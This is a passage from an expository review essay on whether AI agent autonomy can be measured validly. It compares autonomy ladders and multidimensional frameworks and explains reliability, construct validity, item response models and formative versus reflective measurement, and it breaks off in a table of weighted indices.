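# Can the autonomy of AI agents be measured as a valid multidimensional construct?

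## AI agents, autonomy scores and what it takes to validate them

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it take actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, to reach a goal. Agents differ in how much they do without a person involved, and researchers, companies and regulators have started to rate them on this as their degree of autonomy. Some ratings are a single number or level, while others have several dimensions, because an agent might work on long, hard tasks while a person checks each step, or on trivial ones with nobody watching.

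Two coding agents can run the same model with the same tools and differ by one line of configuration that makes one ask its user before every action and the other never ask. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, which has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". People also move from approving each action to letting the agent run without approval as they get used to a product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that newer users let it run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience.

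The two agents should get equal autonomy scores if autonomy means what the model could manage alone, but very different scores if it means how little the user has to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) take the second view, one of several competing definitions, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. By their definition, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also note that an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that earns it alone, if the user is going to click anyway. An accurate autonomy rating can therefore mislead anyone who treats it as a rating of risk.

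Scoring dimensions separately helps somewhat. Suppose raters score agents from one to five, with five the most autonomous, on task scope (the range, length and complexity of the tasks), human relationship (how far people direct, approve, watch or interrupt the agent) and decision sophistication (how much of the planning and choosing the agent does itself). The first agent might get 4, 1 and 4, and the second 4, 5 and 4. Their averages are 3 and 4.3. An agent that scores 3 on everything also averages 3, though it has little in common with the first agent. Three separate scores preserve that difference, provided they really measure three things. But a rater could fairly argue that an agent whose every choice needs approval isn't doing much choosing, and lower the first agent's decision sophistication score too. The scores for human relationship and decision sophistication would then partly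 measure the same thing.

Validation means checking whether scores mean what their users take them to mean, and psychologists have an established set of steps for it. Searches up to early December 2026 found no published study that had applied all of those steps to a scale of agent autonomy. The closest recent candidate is *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026). Presgraves scored six systems alone and describes the result as "not a fully validated psychometric instrument". Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from capability tests and safety benchmarks, and it applies to autonomy only by analogy.

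### Agents, scaffolds and evaluation suites

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside Anthropic's, which is about models directing their own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's wording makes independence part of being an agent, so a system that asks before every action barely qualifies. The broader definition at the start of this section avoids assuming the autonomy that is to be measured.

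The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports that one model produced only plans under a weak scaffold and valid data policies under a strong one. The paper also describes how a heavy scaffold can raise performance while lowering autonomy, since an agent with a detailed script has less left to work out. A score therefore applies to the model and scaffold together, not to the model alone.

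An agent's capability (how well it can perform tasks) is easy to confuse with its permission (what it may do without asking a human). As far as anyone knows, the two coding agents differ only in permission.

Researchers test agents on evaluation suites, which are sets of tasks with an environment and a scoring rule. Most papers call them "benchmarks", a word that also covers plain question-and-answer tests. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tasks are real issues from Python software projects, the environment is the project's code, and automated tests check whether the agent's fix works. The scoring rule does not account for how often the agent asked for help.

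### Who uses autonomy ratings

Cihon and colleagues give three reasons to measure autonomy: assessing risk, choosing controls for safe deployment, and determining who is accountable or liable when something goes wrong. Measurements for the first two purposes already have identifiable users.

Researchers use autonomy levels to decide which systems deserve attention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started from 95 candidate products and documented 30. To be included, a product had to reach at least the second of Feng and colleagues' five levels, at which user and agent plan and carry out the work together, and meet other tests of agency, impact and availability. Anthropic has had its own model, Claude, score a sample of nearly a million individual tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, to see where both scores are high. Feng and colleagues want an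 outside body to issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which a particular agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment changed.

Regulators have an interest in measuring autonomy because the law already refers to it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but it does not define a scale for autonomy. A company that has to show its oversight is proportionate must find a scale elsewhere, and two defensible scales could lead to different amounts of oversight for the same product.

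Liability is the most speculative use. A rating could help divide responsibility between the developer who built an agent and the user who let it run, but only if experts rate the agent consistently. If one expert witness places it at level two and another at level four, the rating doesn't help settle who is responsible.

### Constructs, indicators and factors

Autonomy is what psychologists call a construct, a property that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from things they can observe. Each observed score that serves as evidence is an indicator. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates the distinction with mathematics: people mainly care whether a system can do mathematics, and its score on a particular benchmark is only evidence of that ability.

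Indicators of autonomy might include the share of actions an agent takes without approval, the time it works between human inputs, or a rater's judgement of who made the plan. Each can be misleading. Anthropic measures how long Claude Code works before it stops, and calls this an imperfect proxy, partly because a more capable model may finish the same work sooner and so appear less autonomous when only its speed has changed. Indicators can also conflict. Anthropic's experienced users approve fewer actions in advance than new users do, but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Whether they have given the agent more autonomy depends on the indicator, although Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how they supervise it.

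Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (one goes up as the other goes down) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect agreement in pattern). For example, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 model configurations on twelve capability benchmarks and found a mean correlation of 0.79 between their rankings. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the rest.

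When many indicators correlate like that, a statistician can check whether a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors, would account for the pattern. The calculation shows that the indicators share something, but people have to work out what it is, and they can get it wrong. Kearns found that the dominant factor in a large set of language model results looked like a stand-in for model size. A factor labelled "autonomy" could likewise turn out to be capability, or how recent the product is.

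### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a score across raters, runs or items. Raw agreement between raters exaggerates it. Two raters who each label 90% of agents "high autonomy" at random will agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so careful studies report a statistic that corrects for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no such statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the field as a whole.

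A score is valid to the extent that the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from it. Even a reliable score can have poor validity. If half the log entries marked "user" are automatic messages, two raters who count every such entry as a human approval will agree perfectly, but both will underrate the agent's autonomy. Caban makes the general point that when raters work from a distorted input, their agreement shows only that they share the distortion.

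### A simple model of success on a task

Average success rates mix up two things, how good the agent is and how hard its tasks were. Item response models, which come from educational testing, separate them. The simplest has one number for each agent and one for each task:

logit P(success) = ability − difficulty

The logit of a probability P is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). If an agent has ability 1.5 and a task has difficulty 0.5, the logit of its chance of success is the difference, 1. Its odds of success are then about 2.7 to 1, a probability of about 73%. On a task with difficulty 2.5, the same agent's chance falls to about 27%. When ability and difficulty are equal, it is 50%. The predictions depend only on the difference, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change them, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

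Researchers estimate the agent abilities and task difficulties that best explain a table of successes and failures. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents on four coding suites, and split each agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold. This method is simple, but it relies on the strong assumption that the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. It can't account for a task that strong agents tend to fail and weak agents tend to pass.

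If the first of the two agents from the beginning has a user who approves everything, both agents should succeed at the same rate on the same tasks, so the model would give them the same ability. The model therefore estimates capability rather than autonomy when it is fitted to success and failure. Feng and colleagues say much the same of capability benchmarks generally, since an agent's autonomy can change while its capability stays fixed. To estimate autonomy with this model, researchers would need other items, perhaps whether the agent went ahead without asking at a given decision point. "Difficulty" would then mean how strongly that point called for a question.

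### How rarely anyone checks

Like autonomy scales, many language model benchmarks lack evidence of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Even an argument that the tasks resembled real work could count as evidence. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of the rest had little way to tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

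Definitions were a weak point too. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Anyone building an autonomy scale also starts from a contested definition. The review's percentages are somewhat uncertain, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

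Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) write in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few benchmarks, if any, have been through construct validation. This makes new measures hard to validate, because the traditional test is whether a new measure correlates with an established one, and here the established one may itself be invalid. Desai and colleagues got around this by comparing groups of benchmarks that are said to measure similar things, but autonomy researchers have far fewer instruments to group.

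### The validation steps

A full validation of an autonomy scale would go roughly in this order:

1. Define autonomy and its dimensions precisely enough that two people would apply the definition to an agent in the same way.
2. Decide what counts as one case, and whether autonomy causes its indicators (a reflective model, in which they should correlate) or consists of them (a formative model, in which they need not).
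3. Check reliability by having several raters score the same agents, and by running those agents more than once.
4. Test whether different measures of one dimension agree (convergent validity) and whether measures of different dimensions come apart (discriminant validity).
5. Test whether the scores can be told apart from capability.
6. Find how many factors the scores contain, and compare them with the proposed dimensions.
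7. Test whether agents that are equally autonomous get equal expected scores under different scaffolds, a condition called measurement invariance.
8. Repeat that comparison across evaluation suites, and compare the scores with what agents do in real use.

Researchers can move back and forth between these steps, and they often return to step one after a bad result at step six. But problems in early steps affect later ones. For example, random error in ratings shrinks the correlations that the later steps depend on. If two measures have a true correlation of 0.8 and each has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between their observed scores is 0.4. A researcher who had skipped step three could easily conclude that the two measured different things.

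## Defining autonomy and its proposed dimensions

People use "autonomy" to mean what an agent is able to do, what it is allowed to do, or what it does without help in actual use. They can therefore agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about how autonomous it is.

### One agent, three answers

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that maintains drilling sensor data at ExxonMobil, the oil company they work for. When someone tells it to find and fix gaps in the data, it locates them, reads the job logs to work out the cause, and starts a job to fill them. They judge it capable of doing all of this when given only a goal. But a bad repair can corrupt downstream data, so a person supervises the agent and approves any consequential step.

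Behaviour can differ from both capability and permission. Suppose 100 gaps appear in a month. In a test without help, the agent repairs 90 of them correctly. Its rules let it repair 60 without asking, because a mistake in those would be easy to undo. In practice it still asks before repairing 20 of those 60, so it repairs only 40 on its own. Its autonomy is 90% if the word means capability, 60% if it means permission, and 40% if it means behaviour.

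These figures also change for different reasons. A better model could raise the 90 without affecting the others, while a new company policy would raise the 60. The 40 might rise if the agent asked fewer unnecessary questions, and it could pass 60 if the agent went ahead where it should have asked.

What people do matters too. Some cars drive themselves but need a person ready to take over when the system asks. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2018), the engineering standard for levels of driving automation, that person keeps the standby role even after falling asleep, because the level describes the manufacturer's design rather than what happens in the car. That is reasonable for a product label, but a crash investigator would need to know that the person was asleep.

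Published definitions of agent autonomy differ. Feng and colleagues define it by how far developers designed an agent to work without its user, which is close to permission. Lassiter and Bent define it as the capacity to operate without external guidance, which is a capability. Staufer and colleagues define it as automation with no human in the loop, which could describe either an agent's design or what happens in practice.

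### Single ladders

People who want one number for the autonomy of an AI system often start from the SAE driving levels:

- **Level 0:** the person does all the driving.
- **Level 1:** the system either steers or controls speed, and the person does the rest.
- **Level 2:** the system does both, while the person watches the road and supervises.
- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must take over when it asks.
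- **Level 4:** the system also deals with its own failures, for instance by pulling over, so nobody has to be ready.
- **Level 5:** the same, but wherever and whenever a human driver could manage.

The first four steps up this scale change who does what, and the last changes where the system can do it. SAE International acknowledges that the standard combines these separate axes into one "for simplicity", and it asks people to state a feature's operating conditions along with its level. The level alone can mislead. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, although a level 3 car that handles open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

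More seriously, the SAE levels were never meant to be a measuring instrument. Manufacturers assign them according to what they intended to build, and SAE International says no practical set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level. It also treats the numbers as names for categories, so level 4 is not "better" than level 3, there is no level 2.5, and averaging levels would make no sense. The later edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), keeps the six levels and still bases them on designed roles.

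The 2018 standard advises against the word "autonomous". It explains that roboticists long used the word to mean having both the "ability and authority" to make decisions independently, which combines capability and permission in one term. Others then broadened it to cover almost any automation.

Feng and colleagues built their ladder for AI agents around the role left to the user. Their example products date from June 2025:

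1. **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request (Microsoft Copilot).
2. **Collaborator:** both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any point (OpenAI's Operator).
3. **Consultant:** the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences (Gemini Deep Research).
4. **Approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck or needs approval for something consequential (the coding agent Devin).
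5. **Observer:** the agent decides everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off (Voyager, a research agent that plays Minecraft).

Feng and colleagues use a hypothetical agent to show that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy. The agent helps a user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy, and its model and tools are the same at every level. At level 1, the user decides what to search for and which data to download, while the agent suggests queries and summarises reports. By level 4, the agent picks the datasets itself and stops for things like a missing password. At level 5, it just delivers the report.

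As the level of autonomy rises, the user gives up both approving actions and making the plan. A coding agent that writes every plan itself but needs the user's approval before each action doesn't fit well at any level, because its approvals belong near the bottom of the scale and its planning belongs near the top.

### Frameworks with several dimensions

Engineers working on military robots and drones had run into the same difficulty years earlier. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of workshops to agree on levels of autonomy for unmanned systems. The result was ALFUS, which Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe as having three axes:

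- **Mission complexity** covers such things as the number of subtasks, the uncertainty involved and how much coordination the mission needs.
- **Environmental complexity** covers terrain, weather, obstacles and so on. One proposed measure divides the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would serve its mission. If it has 12 possible moves and 3 would work, the result is 4. In an empty field where every move works it is 1.
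- **Human independence** covers the share of mission time in which people intervene, the share of the plan they made beforehand, and how detailed their instructions are.

Each axis can run from 0 to 10. On the human independence axis, a person steers the machine by remote control at 0. Around the middle, a person approves decisions and spends 36% to 65% of the time working with the machine. At 10, the machine needs almost no human interaction. The working group first called the whole scheme "levels of autonomy", then renamed it "contextual autonomous capability" and kept "autonomy level" for human independence alone, with mission and environment as the context for interpreting that level.

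*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also treats autonomy as one dimension among several. It defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and adapts its autonomy levels, 0 to 5, from the SAE ladder. The other three dimensions are efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity (whether it can break a goal into subgoals and balance them) and generality (how many kinds of task it can handle). The paper led to a *Nature* article with the same four dimensions, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026).

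They score four systems this way. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get 3 for autonomy, but Claude scores two points higher on each of the other dimensions. A Waymo self-driving car has the highest autonomy score, 4, but scores below ChatGPT-3.5 on generality. These scores are their own judgements, and some are debatable. AlphaGo chooses every move without help, so another rater might give it a 4, the score for systems that perform all tasks independently in certain circumstances.

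In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted*, Bent (2025) similarly separates autonomy from goal complexity, environmental interaction, learning and the ability to stay coherent over time.

Zheng and colleagues split the subject differently, with one ladder for permission and another for capability:

| Level | Permission (A1 to A5) | Capability (C1 to C5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person calls the agent for each small task | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning |
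| 2 | The agent advises and a person acts | Reasons well enough to help people decide |
| 3 | The agent acts under supervision | Plans and uses tools to complete a defined task |
| 4 | People set goals and limits but don't approve steps | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | People set policies and the agent decides the rest | Runs a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes |

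A reviewer first assesses capability, which sets the highest permission the agent could have, and then decides whether the risk justifies a lower one. Zheng and colleagues put the data-repair agent at C4 and A3. A second ExxonMobil agent helps engineers review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. They put it at C3 but only A2, because its mistakes could lead to equipment choices that can't be reversed once the equipment is in a well.

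The permission ladder oddly places an agent that only gives advice (A2) above one that carries out small tasks on command (A1). It makes more sense as a ranking of how much an organisation relies on the agent's judgement than of how much the agent does by itself.

The frameworks line up with the three proposed dimensions only roughly:

| Framework | Task scope | Human relationship | Decision sophistication |
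|---|---|---|---|
| ALFUS, Huang and colleagues | Mission and environmental complexity, as context for the autonomy level | Human independence, which is the autonomy level | Split between mission complexity and human independence |
| Driving levels, SAE International | Operating conditions, stated separately except at level 5 | Who drives and who takes over | No separate score; choosing the destination is outside the driving task |
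| User roles, Feng and colleagues | No score | The user's role, which sets the level | Part of the same level |
| Four dimensions, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Generality and goal complexity | Autonomy | Mostly goal complexity |
| Two ladders, Zheng and colleagues | Part of the permission level | Permission level | Mostly capability level |

### Does task scope belong in autonomy?

The rows are most similar in the human relationship column and have little in common in the other two. Task scope is the most problematic. Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to argue that human independence isn't enough. The machine runs a wash cycle without human help, but they say this alone doesn't give it a high autonomy level, and that practitioners should care about its overall capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with their own terminology, which defines the autonomy level as the human independence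 score alone. By that definition, the washing machine has a high autonomy level in a very undemanding context.

Feng and colleagues accept this sort of result. They say that an agent that can only call a calculator but runs continuously in the background, unsupervised, may have high autonomy and low agency, meaning little capacity to act on an intention. On the three-dimensional scale, the same agent might score 1 for task scope, 5 for human relationship and 1 for decision sophistication. Its average of 2.3 would be in the lower half of the scale.

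The calculator agent is harder still to place under the two-ladder scheme. If reviewers put it at C1, its permission can't go above A1, where a person has to call it for each task, but in fact nobody calls it. Zheng and colleagues say that an organisation may give a less capable system more freedom within a tight scope, but their ceiling makes that freedom difficult to record. The ceiling also links the two scores, since a low capability score rules out a high permission score whatever people do in practice.

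Even a framework that gives task scope its own dimensions can still mix scope into its autonomy levels. The levels in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme run from "a single automated task", through automating a range or a majority of tasks, to performing all tasks without oversight. If an agent does one job all day unsupervised, a rater who counts its tasks would give it a 1, but one who notices that it does all of its own tasks without oversight could give it a 5.

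Human relationship is also not quite as settled as the table suggests. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that agents which leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the agents' degree of autonomy, the complexity of their tasks and the nature of human involvement. They thus list human involvement separately from autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues define autonomy by it.

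It seems better to report task scope alongside autonomy than to include it in the autonomy score. A combined score can rise because someone installed a better model or because someone removed a supervisor, and those changes call for different responses. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also lists the context of use separately from the level of autonomy, so a company that scored task scope as part of autonomy could count it twice. The argument for including task scope is that people who use autonomy ratings usually want to know which systems deserve attention, and without it a washing machine gets a high score. But that score would mislead very few people who could also see that the machine's task scope was 1.

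### Content validity

In psychology, content validity is the extent to which a set of indicators covers the whole of a definition and nothing else. An autonomy scale can fail by leaving out part of what autonomy means or by including something that isn't autonomy.

The usual check comes before any agent has a score. Researchers write down the definition, list its parts, and ask a panel of experts whether each proposed indicator is essential to it. One common summary is the content validity ratio:

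CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the size of the panel and n is the number of members who call the indicator essential. If nine out of ten experts call the share of actions that need a user's approval essential, the ratio is (9 − 5)/5, or 0.8. If four call the number of hours a person would need for the task essential, the ratio is −0.2. The panel has to work from one definition of autonomy, because if half its members think of it as a capability and half as a permission, the ratios will mostly reflect that disagreement.

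The three dimensions do unevenly if the definition is Feng and colleagues' one, about how far developers designed an agent to work without its user:

**Task scope** is mostly not part of autonomy, because the range and difficulty of an agent's tasks don't show how involved the user is. Length is a partial exception, since roboticists often define autonomy as operating for a long time without a human operator. But the relevant length is the time between human inputs, which belongs under human relationship. How long the task would take a person is a matter of difficulty.

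**Human relationship** is the core of the definition, but it has several aspects that don't necessarily vary together. For instance, Anthropic's experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often, so an indicator based only on approvals would miss the interruptions.

**Decision sophistication** is defined as the agent's share of the planning and choosing, but the word "sophistication" may lead raters to score how clever the decisions are, which is closer to capability. ALFUS separates the two, counting the share of the plan made by people towards human independence and the ability to replan in real time towards mission complexity. An autonomy scale should use the share, and a different name for the dimension would probably help.

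None of the three dimensions clearly covers whether an agent sets its own goals, although SAE International notes that lawyers usually use "autonomy" to mean self-government. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place goal-setting by the agent itself at the top of goal complexity. Leaving goal-setting out is defensible under the narrow definition, but a high score would then not be evidence that an agent chooses what to pursue.

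Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find the least user involvement an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without any help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it gets level 5. Otherwise, the user offers the kind of help that belongs to level 4, then level 3, and so on until the agent passes.

Suppose two agents have identical rules about when to consult their users, but one runs on a weaker model. The stronger agent passes alone and gets level 5, while the weaker one needs level 3 help to pass. Their design is the same, so under the definition their autonomy should be the same. Harder tasks or a higher pass mark could also lower an agent's level without any change to the agent. The test result therefore depends a good deal on capability, even though Feng and colleagues set out to separate capability from autonomy. Measuring how much help an agent asks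 for, whether or not it needs it, would be closer to their definition. Inspecting an agent's code, as Cihon and colleagues do with their scale, examines its design more directly, but Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how users and agents interact.

### One ladder or a profile

A single ladder of autonomy levels is easier to use than a set of separate dimensions. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers and risk staff often have to assess autonomy alongside engineers, and that people tend to apply complicated frameworks inconsistently or ignore them. A ladder also suits decisions that need one answer, such as the highest level at which an agent is certified to operate. Each level of driving automation defines which tasks the person in the car still has to do, and an autonomy ladder could do the same for users of agents, provided that they hand over tasks in a fixed order.

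The argument for reporting a profile of separate scores is that agents with the same total can need quite different treatment. Huang and colleagues give three sets of scores for mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence that each add up to 15: 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. The second machine does simple missions with little human involvement, and the third does complex missions in an easy environment. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the total means anything useful, and elsewhere say a single index is probably over-simplified.

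Unlike a single overall level, a profile can also show which safeguards an agent needs, because each dimension can point to different ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest continuous monitoring and an override for agents with high autonomy, and stricter safety requirements for those that can affect the physical world. Complex goals make it harder to check that an agent is doing what people wanted, and an agent's generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough.

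A profile takes more work to produce than a single level, and if its three scores always rose and fell together, a regulator would learn little more from them than from one. Collecting the profile first is still safer, because a regulator can later reduce it to a single level with a published rule, such as using only the score for human relationship, but can't recover the profile from the level.

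## Deciding what counts as one case and how the indicators relate to autonomy

Once researchers have defined autonomy, they can record their data in a table with one row for each case and one column for each indicator. Most later tests are calculations on that table, and their results depend on what counts as one case and on whether the indicators are effects of autonomy or parts of it.

### Models, agents and deployments

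A case could be a language model, a model in a particular scaffold, or a deployment, meaning an agent as some organisation runs it.

| One case is | What differs between cases | What has no single value |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Training, size, release date | Tools, approval rules, users' behaviour |
| A model in a scaffold | Also prompts, tools, memory and default settings | Customers' own settings, users' behaviour |
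| A deployment | Also permissions, users and the work they hand over | Anything that changes from task to task |

A model has no score for human relationship on its own, because the same model can run under opposite approval rules. What counts as one case depends largely on how autonomy is defined. If autonomy means capability, the case is a model in a scaffold. If it means permission, the case is also a model in a scaffold when the developer fixes the permissions, but it is the deployment when customers can change them. If it means behaviour, the case is a deployment over a stated period.

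The choice of what counts as one case can create or remove a correlation between dimensions. Suppose three models score 2, 3 and 4 for decision sophistication, and their developers ship them with default approval settings that score 1, 3 and 5 for human relationship. Across the three models at their defaults, the two dimensions correlate perfectly. If customers then run each model at all three settings, the correlation across the nine deployments is zero, even though each model's decision sophistication is unchanged. A researcher who sampled only the defaults might therefore merge two dimensions that a researcher who sampled all nine deployments would keep separate.

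Researchers have no agreed practice for deciding what counts as one case. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that some researchers treat a model as one individual, while others compare the spread of its answers with that of a whole human population, or prompt it to play many personas.

### Many configurations of one model

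Varying the settings is a cheap way to get a large sample. With five models, a researcher could build 200 agents by giving each model 40 combinations of prompts, tools and approval rules. But the 40 agents built on one model share all its peculiarities, so they aren't independent cases. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for the same problem:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

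Here n is the total number of agents, m is the number per model, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between models. If ρ is 0.6, the 200 agents give about as much information about an average as eight independent cases (200/24.4). If the researcher assigned an approval setting in the same way to every model, ρ for that setting is about zero and the correction hardly matters. The effective sample size can therefore differ greatly between indicators.

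Public leaderboards have this problem too. Sühr and colleagues note that the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, lists about 4,500 models, but that many derive from very few pretrained ones. A correlation across thousands of entries may therefore mostly reflect differences among a few model families. Researchers can at least report how many base models they have, give each base model its own baseline in the analysis, and check whether the result holds when they leave out one family at a time.

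The range of cases matters as well as their number. Kearns points out that researchers borrowed factor models from studies of people, who have nothing like the scaling laws that relate a language model's performance to its size. The size-like factor he found couldn't appear in a sample of deployments of one model, because size wouldn't vary.

### Patterns across agents and mechanisms inside them

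Researchers usually find factors by analyzing the scores of many cases together, and those factors need not describe how any single case works. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates this with an imagined example of Einstein taking an intelligence test. Asked to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, he tries some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. He uses perception, memory and insight to reach the answer. General intelligence is a variable that describes how he differs from other people, not a step in that process.

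They also cite simulations by Molenaar and colleagues in which the number of factors behind an individual's scores over time varied between individuals. A model with one or two factors still fitted the data across individuals very well, even when it was wrong for most of them.

A survey of agent products might find one strong factor, with products that can run code also tending to make their own plans and rarely ask for approval. But within a single product, permission to run code may be a line in a settings file, while the tendency to ask for approval comes from the model's training. A factor found across products therefore gives a regulator no reason to expect that making a developer switch off code execution would lead the agent to consult its user more.

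This gap is hard to close with people, because a proper test would require asking someone the same questions again after they had forgotten the earlier attempts. Researchers can restart an agent with its memory cleared, and Sühr and colleagues count such direct interventions among the advantages of studying machines. A researcher could change one agent's approval rule, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the agent's share of the planning changes. If the result differs from agent to agent, the factor describes patterns across the agents on the market better than it describes how individual agents work.

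### Effects of autonomy or parts of it

In a reflective model, the construct causes its indicators:

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the score on indicator i, and η is the construct. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the indicator responds to the construct, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the score, including error. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) uses the autonomy that employees perceive in their jobs as an example. Employees who feel autonomous will tend to endorse both "Doing my work in my own way" and "Making my own decisions". If all the variables are standardised and the errors are unrelated, the model implies that the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. Dropping one indicator makes the measurement less precise but doesn't change which construct is measured.

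In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct:

η = Σwᵢxᵢ + ζ

The weights wᵢ determine how much each indicator contributes, and ζ is the part of the construct that the indicators miss. In the Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, a doctor or midwife gives 0, 1 or 2 for each of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds them up, so every weight is 1 and ζ is zero. The five signs determine the total, so they don't need to correlate with each other, and a low correlation with skin colour would not be a reason to drop heart rate. Dropping it would change what the score measures, because removing a formative indicator removes part of the construct. Edwards cites Bollen and Lennox (1991), among others, for this rule.

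Even the Apgar score isn't a pure case. Lack of oxygen can worsen several of the signs at once, so a physiologist might treat them as effects of one hidden cause. Choosing between the equations requires a view about what causes what.

For an autonomy indicator, it helps to ask what would happen if someone changed it directly:

- **Code execution allowed.** When an administrator switches this on, the agent may do more without a person, so its permission has increased because of the switch. That is formative.
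- **Approval required.** This is formative too, and more clearly so. If autonomy means how far an agent works without its user, removing an approval step is itself an increase in autonomy.
- **Plan chosen by the agent.** If the user's instructions always include a plan, this describes how people have divided the work, and is formative. But suppose researchers count how often an agent settles on a plan without asking when it was free to ask. That count may reflect a tendency the model acquired in training. Other counts of the same tendency should then correlate with it, as a reflective model predicts.

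The two switches could also have a common cause. A cautious company might both forbid code execution and require approvals, so the switches would correlate across companies. A reflective model might fit those data well, but η would represent the company's caution, which isn't a property of the agent.

A mixed model seems most plausible, in which behaviours are reflective indicators of each dimension and a formative rule combines the dimensions. The rule may need to be more than a sum, because permission to run code adds little autonomy if a person must approve every action. If an agent gets one point for being allowed to run code and one for acting without approval, an agent that may run code but always asks first gets the same score as one that may not run code but never asks.

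### What a formative index has to justify

If autonomy is a formative construct, low correlations among task scope, human relationship and decision sophistication don't count against it. This is a good defence of a multidimensional scale, but a researcher who expected high correlations and found low ones could also use it by relabelling the scale as formative afterwards. Edwards warns that low correlations may only result from badly designed reflective indicators, and that no pattern of correlations can establish which model is right. Researchers should therefore commit to a formative or reflective model before they see the data.

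Three dimension scores are too few to test the reflective model. A one-factor model with three indicators has just enough free parameters to fit the data perfectly, so testing its fit requires at least four indicators.

The formative model also does not determine the indicators' weights. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom, in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver* (2015), explain that even with data on a whole population, the same indicators can be combined in infinitely many ways, each giving a different construct. To estimate the weights, a researcher has to add variables that the construct affects, and the estimates then depend on which variables the researcher chooses.

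Suppose one team picks weights that predict damaging actions, and another picks weights that predict hours of work saved. Both call the result "autonomy":

| | Task scope | Human relationship | Decision sophistication | Damage index | Hours index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for damage | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | | |
| Weights for hours saved | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | | |
| Agent A | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
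| Agent B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

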